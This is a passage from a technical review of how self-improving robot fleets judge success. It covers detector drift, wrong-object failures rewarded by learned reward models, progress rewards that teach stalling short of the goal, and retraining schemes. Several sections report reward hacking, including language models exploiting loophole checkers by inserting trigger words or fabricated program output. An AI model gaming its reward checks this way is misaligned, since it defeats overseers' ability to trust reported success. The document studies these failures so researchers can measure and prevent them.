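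The researchers turned the rule into a check to run before training. A team records the starting policy, labels its wrong-object failures and compares the mean score of those failures with the mean score of the episodes they can replace. The check predicted the direction correctly in all nine studies, and in seven of them the prediction was made before training. It needs 120 to 512 labelled episodes, while a single training run uses 5,040. But the team has to know which kind of failure to look for.

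The effect also appeared when the researchers ran policies trained in simulation on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each reward. Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the starting policy, 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on true completion. Success rates, in the same order, were 10.8%, 17.5% and 20.0%.

The repair changed the frames that Robometer scored. After each simulated episode, the program put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place and rendered the frames again. If the robot had opened the upper drawer by mistake, the new frames showed that drawer as it was at the start, so the mistake earned no credit. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. Wrong stacks disappeared in the stacking arrangement where they had become more common, and success there rose from 19%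 to 82%. Rendering the frames again without moving the objects back didn't help. The policies trained this way also made fewer wrong-object errors on the physical arm, where these errors occurred in 10.8% of trials. The method needs a simulator during training, so a fleet that learns from physical episodes can't apply it directly.

These experiments did not run successive rounds of fleet retraining. Each run optimised the policy once, from a fixed starting point, against a frozen reward model. The second cabinet layout came closest to a later round, because its starting policy had already trained on learned rewards. Robometer training raised that policy's wrong-object failures by another 3.8 points, but a single further run can't show whether the growth would continue or level off.

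### Stopping short of the goal

A progress reward can teach a robot to avoid finishing. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, explain this with a model that estimates progress $\Phi$ on a scale from 0 to 1. An obvious choice of reward is the progress made in each step, $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. Reinforcement learning normally discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 for each step of delay. The total is then

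$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t).$$

The first term depends only on the start. The rest is largest when the robot reaches a state with high estimated progress and stays there.

Suppose a robot holds a peg at the mouth of a socket, with progress at 0.9. If it pushes, it has a 70% chance of finishing and a 30% chance of dropping the peg, which would reduce progress to 0.2 and leave no time for another try. The expected reward for pushing is $0.7 \times 0.1 - 0.3 \times 0.7$, or −0.14. Waiting earns zero, so the policy learns to wait. A detector with a loose threshold may also mistake a peg at the mouth of the socket for a finished insertion.

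Tan and colleagues use a different reward,

$$r = r_{\text{done}} + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t),$$

where $r_{\text{done}}$ is 1 on completion and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.99$, waiting at 0.9 now costs 0.009 per step, while pushing has an expected reward of about +0.55. On three physical tasks, the average success rate was 85.0% with this reward and 41.3% without the correction. The uncorrected policies reached states that were good enough and stayed there.

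The correction removes the reason to stall, but the task still counts as complete when the same model's progress estimate reaches 0.95, so a failure that scores 0.95 earns the full reward. Tan and colleagues also warn that a policy will explore states unlike the model's training data, where scores can be far too high. Their optional safeguard estimates progress both from the start and back from the goal, and gives the result less weight when the two estimates disagree.

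### Which false positives a policy finds

Experiments on language models show most clearly which errors spread, because researchers can build a loophole into an otherwise perfect checker. Egashira and colleagues did this with arithmetic problems, and one of the checkers also accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, much as a success detector accepts near misses. Its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50 of 500. After that, almost every answer earned the reward, so the model had little to learn from, and its accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained with a perfect checker.

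Other checkers accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to working that was mostly correct. When it was "python", they wrote something like a program and made up its output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the model already produced the triggering behaviour and whether that behaviour tended to accompany correct answers. Behaviours that tended to accompany wrong answers led to collapse if they were common and died out if they were rare. Behaviours that tended to accompany correct answers could spread even if they were rare at first. For a robot, such a behaviour might be carrying the can to the near edge of the basket, which sometimes ends in success and sometimes in a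 look-alike.

When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, its false-positive rate started lower, but training produced worse results. The one-sided reward probably taught the models to guess too high or too low.

Many false positives never become more common during training. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, because the policy cannot cause them. In one example they describe, incomplete software tests passed some wrong programs, but the number of false positives did not grow over 800 training steps. In another experiment, researchers planted eight biases in language-model judges. The trained models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. A policy also has to be capable enough to trigger an error, so one that was harmless with a weak policy may become a problem with a better one.

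### Filtering and reinforcement learning compared

Filtering only selects from episodes that the old policy has already produced. If the detector accepts half of all episodes, one round of exact imitation can at most double any failure mode's overall share. Reinforcement learning repeatedly collects and scores new episodes from the changing policy, so a rare behaviour can become common within a single run. Each drawer run had 40 batches, and each batch was a chance to reinforce behaviour that had scored well.

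A filter with a threshold of 0.8 also gives the same weight to episodes scored 0.81 and 0.99, whereas reinforcement learning on the raw score favours the one scored 0.99. This is a problem if the detector's most confident verdicts are wrong. When Luo and colleagues ranked 20,992 episodes from the second cabinet layout by Robometer score, 13 of the top 16 were wrong-object failures.

A hard filter's weakness is that it gives full weight to every episode that passes, however doubtful. In a language-model study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker with a precision of only 25% to 39% improved training when it was used to adjust the weights of votes on the right answer, but made training worse when it was used as a hard filter.

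With filtering, the team can label some of the new policy's episodes between rounds and measure the detector's error rates again. A reinforcement-learning run may go through many different policies before anyone checks those rates. Some teams retrain the detector on the policy's latest failures during the run, but otherwise the error rates measured beforehand may be out of date well before the run ends.

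## How much has detector error moved where someone measured it?

Huang and colleagues made the most detailed measurement so far, using the practice loop from the soup example. A success classifier for a simulated robot arm wrongly accepted an average of 5% of failures in the first round and 32% in the sixth. The rate varied widely between runs and didn't climb steadily. A few other studies measured how well a detector works after the policy or place changes, nearly always in simulation, where the true outcome of every episode is readily available.

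### A classifier followed for up to eight rounds

Huang and colleagues used three LIBERO tasks, in which the arm puts alphabet soup, cream cheese or barbecue sauce into a basket. Published policies already solved these tasks and left nothing to improve, so the researchers took a policy trained on a different set of LIBERO tasks and adapted it with a few demonstrations. Their three starting policies succeeded in 66%, 75% and 49% of 1,000 test episodes.

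Each round followed the soup example, with 300 attempts for training and then 300 evaluation episodes each for the current policy and the retrained candidate. The researchers also retrained the classifier on its own labels, as some published loops do. The simulator's success check provided the true outcomes, which the training process had no access to.

For each task, the choice to keep or reject the candidate was based on the classifier's verdicts in three runs and on a sealed evaluation in three others. All 18 runs went through five rounds, for 90 rounds, and eight of the nine classifier-based runs continued for three more, bringing the total to 114. The ninth was stopped after five rounds because it had kept a policy that scored worse in the sealed evaluation, so the averages for later rounds leave out the run with the clearest wrong decision.

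### Judge error and transfer gap

A loop can report a false gain because its detector mislabels episodes. It can also report a gain that is real under the loop's own test conditions but doesn't carry over to new ones. Huang and colleagues call the first problem judge error and the second the transfer gap. Let $\hat\Delta$ be the gain the detector reports, $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ the true gain under the loop's own test conditions, and $\Delta$ the true gain under sealed conditions. Then

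$$\hat\Delta - \Delta = \underbrace{(\hat\Delta - \Delta_{\text{in}})}_{\text{judge error}} + \underbrace{(\Delta_{\text{in}} - \Delta)}_{\text{transfer gap}}.$$

A more accurate detector reduces only the judge error.

For a success detector, judge error follows from the error rates. A detector that accepts every real success overstates a policy's success rate by $f(1-s)$, the share of all episodes that are wrongly accepted failures. With a prime for the new policy, the judge error is

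$$f'(1-s') - f(1-s).$$

If the detector overstates both policies' success rates by ten points, the errors cancel and the reported gain is correct. Drift makes the two errors differ, so they no longer fully cancel and the reported gain is wrong.

In the basket tasks, the loop's test conditions and the sealed ones came from the same distribution, so the transfer gap was zero apart from noise, and false gains came from judge error. In rounds two to five, the reported gain exceeded the true gain by at least ten percentage points in 13 of 72 rounds. At least half of the runs that reached a ten-point gap did so by the third round.

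The study's driving loop had both judge error and a transfer gap. It used a learned critic to estimate a rule-based driving score between 0 and 1. In one variant, the first reported gain was too high by 0.095 on average, with 0.070 from judge error and 0.025 from the transfer gap. In other runs, which started from a published driving policy, the true score rose by 0.047 to 0.058 on the loop's own evaluation frames but fell by 0.075 to 0.107 in a city the loop had never used. Even a perfect detector would have reported a gain in those runs, because it would have scored only the loop's own frames.

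### What happened to the false-positive rate

The averages of 0.05 and 0.32 come from the basket runs in which the classifier decided. Individual runs ranged from 0 to 0.23 in the first round and from 0 to 1 in the last. Across both kinds of run, the false-positive rate exceeded 0.2 in 31 of the 114 rounds. It rose when a candidate happened to fail in ways the classifier accepted, and often fell again with the next candidate. The average rate for a general-purpose vision-language model that nobody retrained also varied by round, between 0.28 and 0.46.

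The sixth-round peak is an average of eight runs, and one of them raises it a lot. In that run, the classifier accepted all 68 of the candidate's failures. It had stopped recognising failures after retraining on a round that contained none (covered in the section on retraining the detector). If the eight runs are weighted equally, the other seven average about 0.22.

The rates for single rounds are also less certain than 300 episodes would suggest. Each set of 300 covered 50 starting positions with six random seeds each, and in 93% of cases all six attempts from the same position had the same outcome. A policy with 36 failures may therefore have failed from only six or seven positions, and one additional difficult position could change its false-positive rate considerably.

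Many of the policies behind these figures were rejected, so the figures don't track a series of steadily improving policies. In the runs with a sealed evaluation, only 12 of 45 candidates were put into service. In rounds six to eight of the other runs, none of the 24 candidates passed the classifier's test, so the sixth-round peak comes entirely from discarded policies. The experiment is good evidence that retraining a policy can greatly change a detector's error rate, but weaker evidence about a fleet in which each new policy is actually better than the last.

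### The round with 65 accepted look-alikes

The candidate policy in the look-alike round failed in 196 of its 300 evaluation episodes, so its true success rate was 35%, below that of the weakest starting policy. The classifier accepted 65 of the failures. If it also accepted all 104 successes, its estimate of the success rate was 56%, and 62% of the episodes it accepted were real successes.

The object did not reach the goal region in any of the 65. Huang and colleagues show two of them, the cans held at the basket's edge, which the retrained classifier scored 0.73 and 0.88. The pre-loop copy scored both higher, so retraining did not cause the mistake, at least in these two cases.

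A team relying on the classifier's overall false-positive rate of 0.11 would have expected it to accept about 22 of the 196 failures, a third of the number it accepted.

### A driving critic in an unfamiliar city

A detector's error rate can change just as much when the policy stays the same. Huang and colleagues fitted the driving critic to 20,000 frames from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and tested it before any policy had trained on its choices. Its false-positive rate, the share of proposals with a true score of zero that it rated above its threshold, was 0.164 on frames from those cities and 0.383 on frames from Boston.

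The critic also became worse at ranking proposals, with the rank correlation between its scores and the true ones falling from 0.74 to 0.40. In the familiar cities, the proposal it scored highest out of 20 was better than the policy's first choice by an average of 0.010, but in Boston it was worse by an average of 0.042.

New recordings from the three familiar cities made little difference, with a false-positive rate of 0.18, which suggests that the move to Boston caused the increase. The result therefore isn't evidence of drift caused by retraining a policy. A fleet could see a similar jump when it adds a site. If it adds a site and retrains its policy in the same week, the team will need outcome labels from both the old and new sites to separate the two effects.

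After the first round of the driving loop, the critic's errors mostly went in the other direction, and it tended to underestimate how much the candidate had improved on the loop's own frames. The average judge error over the main runs was −0.05. Drift can therefore make improvement look smaller than it is, as well as larger.

### A fixed judge and a policy that improved

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, studied a policy that improved a great deal while the detector stayed the same. A simulated arm had to put a cube in a tray with a low rim. The detector was a general-purpose vision-language model that received one final image from a low camera in front of the tray.

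The researchers concentrated on hovers, failures in which the gripper still holds the cube above the tray floor when the episode ends. The gap under the cube is easy to see when the cube is above the tray's rim, but the rim can hide the gap when the cube is lower. In a separate test, the model accepted as successes none of 160 hovers above the rim and 148 of 160 below it.

The policy was a scripted controller with adjustable settings, such as the height at which to stop and the probability of letting go. In each round, it made 100 attempts, and the researchers refitted its settings to the successes that the simulator confirmed. They did not use the model's outputs in training, so the policy could not learn to exploit them. For comparison, they also ran the controller without training and with refitting to all its attempts, successful or not. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions and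 pools the first five rounds after the starting one.

| | No training | Refitted to all attempts | Refitted to true successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that ended in a hover | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Share of hovers below the rim | 31% | 46% | 53% |
| Share of hovers the model accepted | 31% | 41% | 50% |
| Accepted hovers as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |

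These measurements show the same pattern as the earlier example in which retraining fixed the grasping. The model missed a larger share of the remaining hovers, but hovers that it accepted as successes became more than five times rarer overall. As in that example, the higher miss rate would matter mainly if the robot used the model to decide when to try again.

About half of the increase came from refitting alone, since refitting to all attempts raised the accepted share by about 10 points without improving the policy. Selecting true successes added about 9 more points. The controller also used the same height setting whether it released the cube or held on, so when its successful placements became lower, its hovers did too. A neural network may not link the two heights. The result covers one detector, one task and one camera position, and the improved policy produced only 175 hovers in 10,000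 attempts.

The model's apparent error rate rose before any training. An earlier test set contained only hovers above the rim, and the model accepted none of them. It accepted 31% of the hovers from the untrained controller because some of those were lower. Replacing the unrepresentative test set therefore raised the rate by 31 percentage points, more than the 19 points added by the later change in the policy, which brought it to 50%.

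Guan and colleagues also tested a calculation much like the one in the previous section, which multiplies each failure mode by a fixed acceptance rate in every round. They applied it to eight settings in which a model's verdicts did select the training episodes. Its predictions differed from the measured failure rates by an average of 5.1 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for a prediction of no change. In one setting, it predicted that 0.3% of final attempts would end in the failures it tracked, but 16.0% did. A failure mode's acceptance rate can change, because a mode such as hovering includes both easy and hard cases.

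### Failure programs after one round of retraining

The programs that an AI agent wrote for Qi and colleagues lost much of their accuracy after one policy update. The table shows the share of failed episodes that the unchanged programs assigned to the correct kind of failure.

| Benchmark | Policy's success rate, before and after | Old policy's failures | New policy's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
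| BEHAVIOR-1K, six household tasks | 23%, 29% | 97% | 54% |
| RoboTwin, 50 two-armed tasks | 79%, 90% | 94% | 60% |
| RoboCasa, ten kitchen tasks | 79%, 88% | 94% | 72% |

Detector accuracy fell most on the benchmark where the policy's success rate rose least. One of its tasks, canning meat, suggests why. The robot has to take a jar out of a cabinet, open it and put a sausage inside. Neither policy completed the task, but the old one failed to get the jar out in 51% of episodes and the new one in 12%. More of the new policy's episodes failed at opening the jar (40%, up from 24%) or at putting the sausage in. The failures moved to later steps without changing the success rate, so a stable success rate doesn't mean the detector is still up to date.

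These programs read the positions and states of objects directly from the simulator, whereas success detectors judge camera images. The percentages in the table also cover only episodes already known to have failed, so they measure how well the programs identified the kind of failure, not how well they could tell failure from success.

The drop would probably be smaller in an ordinary success detector, for two reasons. First, Qi and colleagues trained the policy to avoid or recover from the failures that the programs recognised, which probably made those failures disappear faster than filtering would. Second, a new kind of failure counted as a miss if no program existed for it, whereas a success detector could reject the episode without knowing what had gone wrong. After the agent revised the programs using the new policy's failures, the programs classified 93% to 96% of those same failures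 correctly, so it was possible to recognise the new failures from the simulator's data.

### The missing measurements on physical robots

No published study appears to have tracked a success detector's false-positive rate from round to round on physical robots while only the policy changed. Huang and colleagues leave multi-round loops on hardware to future work. They also surveyed 56 self-improvement loops in robot manipulation and driving, counting single training steps as loops. Only two, both in driving, reported complete results for every round. Eleven measured their judge's error, but none both reported complete results for every round and measured a case of a policy exploiting its judge.

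The closest hardware evidence comes from the physical drawer trials of Luo and colleagues, where wrong-object failures rose from about 9% of failures under the starting policy to 29% after Robometer training. On the physical videos, Robometer gave the starting policy's wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all of that policy's trials. Robometer's false-positive rate therefore probably rose, but the study doesn't give a rate for each policy. The training also took place in simulation, in single runs rather than successive rounds.

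Other hardware results leave the cause or the timing unclear. The classifier in the *EvoHIL* candy-pushing experiment lost accuracy on a physical arm, but the drops came when the researchers changed the scene. *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports 90–95% accuracy for its completion judge. That range doesn't show how accuracy changed between rounds or how it differed between failed and successful attempts.

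Such audits are possible when the correct answers are known. Outside robotics, *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) checked its training labels against reference answers in every round. The accuracy of one kind of label fell from 87.1% to 54.9%, though the problems also grew larger. On a physical robot, a person or a dedicated sensor would have to supply the correct answers for each new policy.

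Even in simulation, none of these robot studies reports calibration by round, so it isn't known whether a score of 0.9 kept the same meaning as the policy changed. No one has combined the two most useful designs by following a detector round by round while a neural policy steadily improves. The basket runs reported results by round, but they produced few lasting improvements. The tray experiment did show improvement, but it used a scripted controller and pooled results across rounds.

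## What have self-improving robots and fleets used to judge success?

Self-improving robots and fleets have mostly relied on people to judge success, either by labelling the episodes themselves or by labelling the examples that trained a detector. A success rate that rises over several rounds is evidence about a detector only if the detector judged the episodes, and some of the largest fleet studies had no automatic success detector.

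### MT-Opt, a detector that people kept correcting

*MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) trained one policy for 12 lifting and placing tasks on seven robot arms at Google. Over 16 months the arms recorded nearly 800,000 episodes. An episode took about 25 seconds, so the fleet could produce around 23,000 a day. A motorised bin shuffled the objects between attempts, so nobody had to reset the scene. Labelling every episode by hand at that pace would have been a huge job.

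A single neural network judged success on all 12 tasks. It estimated the probability of success from the task's name and three images of the final scene. Two of the three cameras served only the detector, because people often couldn't tell from a single view whether the robot had succeeded.

To add a task, a person spent about half an hour filming pairs of outcomes, one success and one failure. Some failures were near misses, such as an object next to the plate instead of on it. Between pairs, the person changed the lighting, the objects and the background so the network would not learn to rely on them.

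Once the robots began to practise, they ran into states where the detector was wrong. Kalashnikov and colleagues attribute this to changes in lighting and background, and to new states that the robots discovered (drift caused by the policy). They labelled images of these states by hand, retrained the detector and repeated this until it was reliable, ending with about 5,000 labelled images per task.

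They published error rates for one version of the detector, measured on images from a robot that had contributed nothing to its training. Depending on the task, it accepted between 0% and 2% of failures and rejected between 0% and 10% of successes. Even with these low rates, many accepted images can be failures when failures far outnumber successes, as they did on the harder tasks. The test images for lifting a banana showed 510 successes and 5,745 failures. With a true-positive rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector would accept about 500 of the successes and 57 of the failures, so about one in ten accepted images would show a failure.

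The detector also had to distinguish between tasks, since MT-Opt reused each episode to train related tasks. An episode in which the robot lifted a carrot counted as a success for "lift any object" and a failure for "lift the banana". If the detector misclassified the carrot as a banana, the policy would learn to lift the wrong object. The false-positive rate on episodes from other tasks reached 9% for lifting a milk carton.

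Further practice helped most clearly on two tasks that the team added later. After a first batch of attempts, the policy picked up a cloth 70% of the time and covered an object with it 44% of the time. More practice raised these rates to 92% and 79%. As the system is described, the detector grades episodes during both training and evaluation, so its errors may have affected these numbers too.

### Fleets in which people label the episodes

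Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π∗0.6*, tested a method called RECAP on two-armed robots that folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso. People labelled each practice episode as a success or a failure, and the label determined the reward. For an episode that ends at step $T$, the reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the episode succeeded,}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the episode failed,}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

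where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large penalty. A value function, which is a model that predicts the total reward still to come, learns from these numbers. In successful episodes, it learns to predict how many steps remain. RECAP then uses the value function to tag each recorded action as an improvement or not, and the policy trains on the actions together with their tags. A learned model therefore grades the individual actions, but people decide which episodes succeeded.

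Under this formula, the total reward in a failed episode from step $t$ onwards is $-(T-t) - C_{\text{fail}}$. If someone labelled the episode a success, the total would be $-(T-t)$, so the value function's training target would be too high by $C_{\text{fail}}$ at every step, including those long before the robot's mistake.

In each round, Amin and colleagues retrained the value function on all the data collected for the task so far. They started both the value function and the policy from their pre-trained versions instead of the previous round's. They found this useful for avoiding drift over several rounds, though the fresh human labels probably helped too.

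The experiments followed two tasks for two rounds. For T-shirt folding, four robots collected 300 episodes per round without human corrections. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the second mainly made the robots faster. For box assembly, each round had 600 autonomous attempts and 360 in which a person could step in. In a stricter folding test, where the collar had to be centred and face up, the policy succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 episodes. Human annotators also judged the evaluation episodes.

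*Learning from Fleet Experience*, the study with up to 96 robots, also relied on human operators to label each attempt as a success or failure and to reset the scene. The policy first learned from human demonstrations and corrections, then trained only on actions from the robots' own successful episodes. Its average success rate over five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. On phone packaging, the task with 96 robots, the rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The evaluation used two robots that had not collected any training data.

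This study used failures as search queries. The program took up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end of a failed attempt and searched the successful episodes for similar moments. The policy then trained more often on what the robots had done in those moments. This design would be risky with an automatic detector. If the detector accepted a failure that looked like a success, that episode would be among the ones the program searched. Because it would closely resemble other near misses, the search would probably select it often, and the policy would practise the mistake it was supposed to unlearn.

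In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy on a fleet of 16 two-armed robots. Four of its tasks involved restocking a grocery store, and the other four were long jobs such as brewing tea and packing shoes. The reward was 1 if an episode ended in success and 0 otherwise. Operators could intervene during practice, but the paper doesn't state who or what decided whether an episode had succeeded.

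In the final evaluation, trained human evaluators gave each step of a long task 1 point for a clean success, half a point for a success with a small flaw or one retry, and nothing for a failure. The average score over all eight tasks was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for a policy trained only on demonstrations. Training on stored data had already raised it to 0.88, so the four hours of fleet practice added the last 0.07. The 0.95 combines success rates for the grocery tasks with step scores for the long ones, although it is often quoted as a success rate. A robot that cleanly completes seven of eight steps scores 0.875 without finishing the task.

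Human labels are practical in fleets like these partly because someone already has to reset the task, for example by putting the phone back beside its box or crumpling the shirt again. That person can record the outcome with little extra work. MT-Opt had automated its resets, so nobody was standing at each robot to record outcomes. Other fleets that automate their resets will probably also have to choose between paying for labels and relying on a detector.

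### Detectors that judge without people

Ghasemipour and colleagues went furthest in removing people from labelling. In their experiments on physical robots, they also used the frozen steps-to-go model described earlier to detect success and end the episode. One operator could watch several robots and stop an attempt by hand, for example when a robot station got into a bad configuration. They trained the policy on each batch of episodes, then discarded the batch and collected a new one.

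On LanguageTable, a tabletop set-up in which a robot pushes blocks, the success rate rose from 45% to 75% with practice that took only 10% more robot time. Collecting eight times as many demonstrations instead raised it to 60%. The robots also learned skills far outside the demonstrations, so the frozen model had to judge behaviour unlike its training recordings. This is encouraging for frozen detectors, but the evidence is indirect, because a policy can learn a new skill from a model that makes many mistakes, as long as the model is right often enough to guide the policy's learning.

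A compromise is to correct the detector once, before practice begins. In *SARM2*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on demonstrations to recognise the kind of movement the robot is making, such as pouring or pulling, and then estimate what share of the task remains. They let the first policy attempt the task, had people annotate about 100 of those attempts, and adapted the reward model to them. The model then labelled all further episodes in a loop called SPIRAL, with no more human labels.

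The policy's success rate rose from 58% to 100% at folding shorts and from 50% to 90% at cleaning a whiteboard. According to Huang and colleagues, people carried out the final evaluation, so these gains don't depend on the reward model's outputs. The reward model, SARM2, was far from perfect at classifying policy episodes on the whiteboard task. It scored 0.667 on a scale from −1 to 1 in tests by Chen and colleagues, which was better than the other models they tried.

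The 100 annotated attempts all came from the weakest policy in the loop. Later policies may fail in different ways, and the reward model was not trained on labelled examples of those failures. The gains suggest that this did no serious harm on these two tasks.

VLAW, which improves a policy together with a learned simulator, used the fine-tuned vision-language model with the 0.8 threshold described earlier. Huang and colleagues list two rounds for it, with partial results by round and a measurement of the detector's error. They also list another system, ENPIRE, with an automatic criterion that combines readings from several sensors, but they list no measured error for it, so it is hard to know how much the extra sensors helped.

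Some tasks are hard to judge even before anyone retrains the policy. Suppose a classifier for folding socks mislabels 15% of successes and 15% of failures. If a policy succeeds in half its attempts, 85% of the attempts labeled as successes will be real successes. If it succeeds in only a fifth of its attempts, as a weak policy might at the start of practice, that precision falls to 59%, and the other 41% of the attempts it learns to imitate will be failures.

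### The main studies side by side

The table leaves out VLAW and ENPIRE. "Continuous" means that the robots received updated policies while they worked, without separate rounds.

| Study | Robots and tasks | Rounds | Judge of the practice episodes | Did the judge change? | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalashnikov and colleagues | 7 arms; 12 lifting and placing tasks, others added later | Continuous, 16 months | Detector trained on human labels | Yes, people kept labelling its mistakes | Cloth picking 70% to 92%, covering 44% to 79% |
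| Ghasemipour and colleagues | LanguageTable and two-armed Aloha robots | Many short cycles | Steps-to-go model on physical robots | No | LanguageTable 45% to 75% |
| Amin and colleagues | Two-armed robots; laundry, boxes, espresso | 2 | People | No, but the value function was new each round | Failures roughly halved on the hardest tasks |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 robots; 8 tasks | Continuous, 4 hours | Not stated | Not stated | Average score 0.88 to 0.95 |
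| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | 16 to 96 robots, depending on the task; 5 tasks | Continuous | People | No | Average success 81.0% to 97.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | 2 household tasks | 3 | Reward model | Once, before the loop | Shorts 58% to 100%, whiteboard 50% to 90% |

None of the six studies appears to have reported a success detector's error rates round by round. Two of them had no detector because people judged every practice episode.

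### What 56 improvement loops reported

The survey by Huang and colleagues, which covers 24 loops in robot manipulation and 32 in driving, suggests that this gap is common. The two loops mentioned earlier have complete reported results for every round, and nine others have partial ones.

Of the eleven loops that measured their judge's error, only two, the manipulation loops VLAW and WMPO, reported even partial results by round. The two loops with complete results by round did not measure their judge's error. These loops therefore provide very little evidence of how a judge's accuracy changes as a policy improves.

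For 20 of the 24 manipulation loops, the papers don't give the number of rounds. The longest of the other four, Q-Planning, ran for five rounds, and a person judged every episode. People alone judged the outcomes in three more of the 24 loops, and they worked alongside a classifier in another three. The rest used simulators, learned models, sensors, fixed goal conditions or a few test trials.

The survey makes reporting look somewhat worse than it is. It counts single training steps as loops, and a study with only one step has no later rounds to report. Many of the driving entries are single-step studies. The survey's manipulation list also omits MT-Opt, the steps-to-go study, *Learning while Deploying* and the 96-robot study. Adding them would probably not provide the missing data on later rounds, since MT-Opt's published error rates describe only one version of its detector.

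### Why rising success says little about drift

People labeled the episodes in RECAP and the 96-robot study, so the rising success rates are strong evidence that practice works when the labels are good. They don't show whether a detector would have stayed accurate over the same rounds, because no detector was used to judge success.

Even when a detector supplies the labels, the policy can improve while the detector gets much worse. In the earlier example where retraining fixed the grasping, the detector's false-positive rate rose almost eightfold, yet the training data became slightly cleaner. A policy trained on such data may well keep improving, and its success rate would not show that the detector had become less accurate.

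Good final results also leave few failures on which to test a detector. On phone packaging, the 96-robot policy failed in only 2 of 120 evaluation trials. Even if a detector had judged those trials and rejected both failures, its false-positive rate could still plausibly have been anywhere from zero to more than 70%. The shorts-folding result included no failures, so the final false-positive rate cannot be measured.

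A short study can also end before drift becomes visible. RECAP and VLAW reported two rounds, and SARM2 reported three. In the basket experiments, the gap between reported and true gains often didn't reach ten points until the third round. Studies whose robots got worse are less likely to be published, which would make detectors look more reliable than they are.

People confirmed that SARM2's policy improved, so its reward model can't have been wrong enough to ruin the policy within three rounds. We can't be as confident of this when a study's detector also graded the final evaluation, because the detector's errors could have produced part of the gain.

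The studies with human labels could still provide the missing measurements. For box assembly, Amin and colleagues collected 600 autonomous attempts in each of two rounds, and people labelled the outcomes. Anyone with those recordings could run a frozen detector on both sets and measure how its false-positive rate changed between the two policies, without running a robot again. This would not show how the rate would have changed if the policies had been trained on the detector's labels.

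## Should the detector be retrained with the policy, apart from it, or not at all?

Retraining a detector helps only if its new labels contain information the detector did not already have. Labels from people or dedicated sensors can train it to reject failures it used to accept. If it retrains on its own verdicts, its mistakes become training examples. In the basket experiments, a detector retrained this way was usually no better than a copy that was not retrained, and in a few rounds it was much worse.

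### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Source of the detector's new labels | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | None | The new policy's failures may be ones the detector has always accepted |
| Refreshed on its own labels | The detector's own verdicts | Retraining confirms its mistakes |
| Refreshed on outside labels | People, sensors or a simulator's check | The labels may be too few, or come from the wrong conditions |
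| Trained as an adversary | Everything the policy does counts as a failure | The detector may learn to reject real successes |

In the adversarial setup, the detector learns to tell the policy's behaviour apart from a set of success examples, while the policy learns to make its behaviour indistinguishable from those examples.

Teams can also combine arrangements, as the SARM2 team did when it corrected its reward model once and then froze it.

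### Same round or same labels?

"Retraining the detector with the policy" can mean updating both in the same round or training both on the same labels. A team might retrain both on the same night but use 100 episodes labelled by a person for the detector, so the detector's labels are independent even though the timing is shared. Another team might retrain its detector a month after its policy, but the detector gains nothing from the delay if its training labels are verdicts it had saved itself.

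Retraining can correct the detector's mistakes only if the labels come from a source other than the detector. For example, the detector might give a score of 0.95 to an episode in which the robot holds a can at the basket's edge. Retraining on the detector's own label, "success", would raise that score, while retraining on a person's label, "failure", would lower it.

A detector can sometimes learn from its own labels. If the lighting changes and it still judges most episodes correctly, training on those labels can teach it what success looks like in the new light. This doesn't work for failures that look like successes, because the detector consistently mislabels them.

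A detector retrained in every round is still one policy behind, because it is trained on the current policy's episodes and then scores the next policy's. Retraining can also distort comparisons between policies. Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time and the detector accepts all its successes. If retraining raises the detector's false-positive rate from 0.1 to 0.4, the reported success rate rises from 82% to 88% even though the policy hasn't changed. Huang and colleagues avoided this by scoring both policies with the same version of the detector.

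The policy and the detector can also share weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training. Sharing saves memory and lets the detector use visual features that the policy has learned. But every policy update then changes the detector too, so a team that wants a frozen detector has to keep a separate copy. Sharing can also make the policy and the detector fail on the same cases. If the shared features don't capture the gap between the can and the basket floor, the policy can't learn to close the gap and the detector can't learn to reject attempts that leave it. The main refresh experiments varied labels and schedules but not weight sharing, so the case for separate weights rests on this reasoning.

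### Refreshing on the detector's own labels

The basket loop retrained its classifier every round on the classifier's own verdicts. Huang and colleagues later repeated each keep-or-reject test on the recordings from all 114 rounds, using a copy of the classifier from before the loop. The decision differed in only seven rounds.

| True gain of the new policy (points) | Its failures | Share accepted, refreshed | Share accepted, frozen | Decision, refreshed | Decision, frozen |
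|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15.3 | 89 | 46% | 10% | Undecided | Reject |
| −35.0 | 97 | 53% | 7% | Undecided | Reject |
| −13.6 | 36 | 100% | 0% | Undecided | Reject |
| −22.6 | 68 | 100% | 0% | Undecided | Reject |
| +10.9 | 19 | 47% | 21% | Accept | Undecided |
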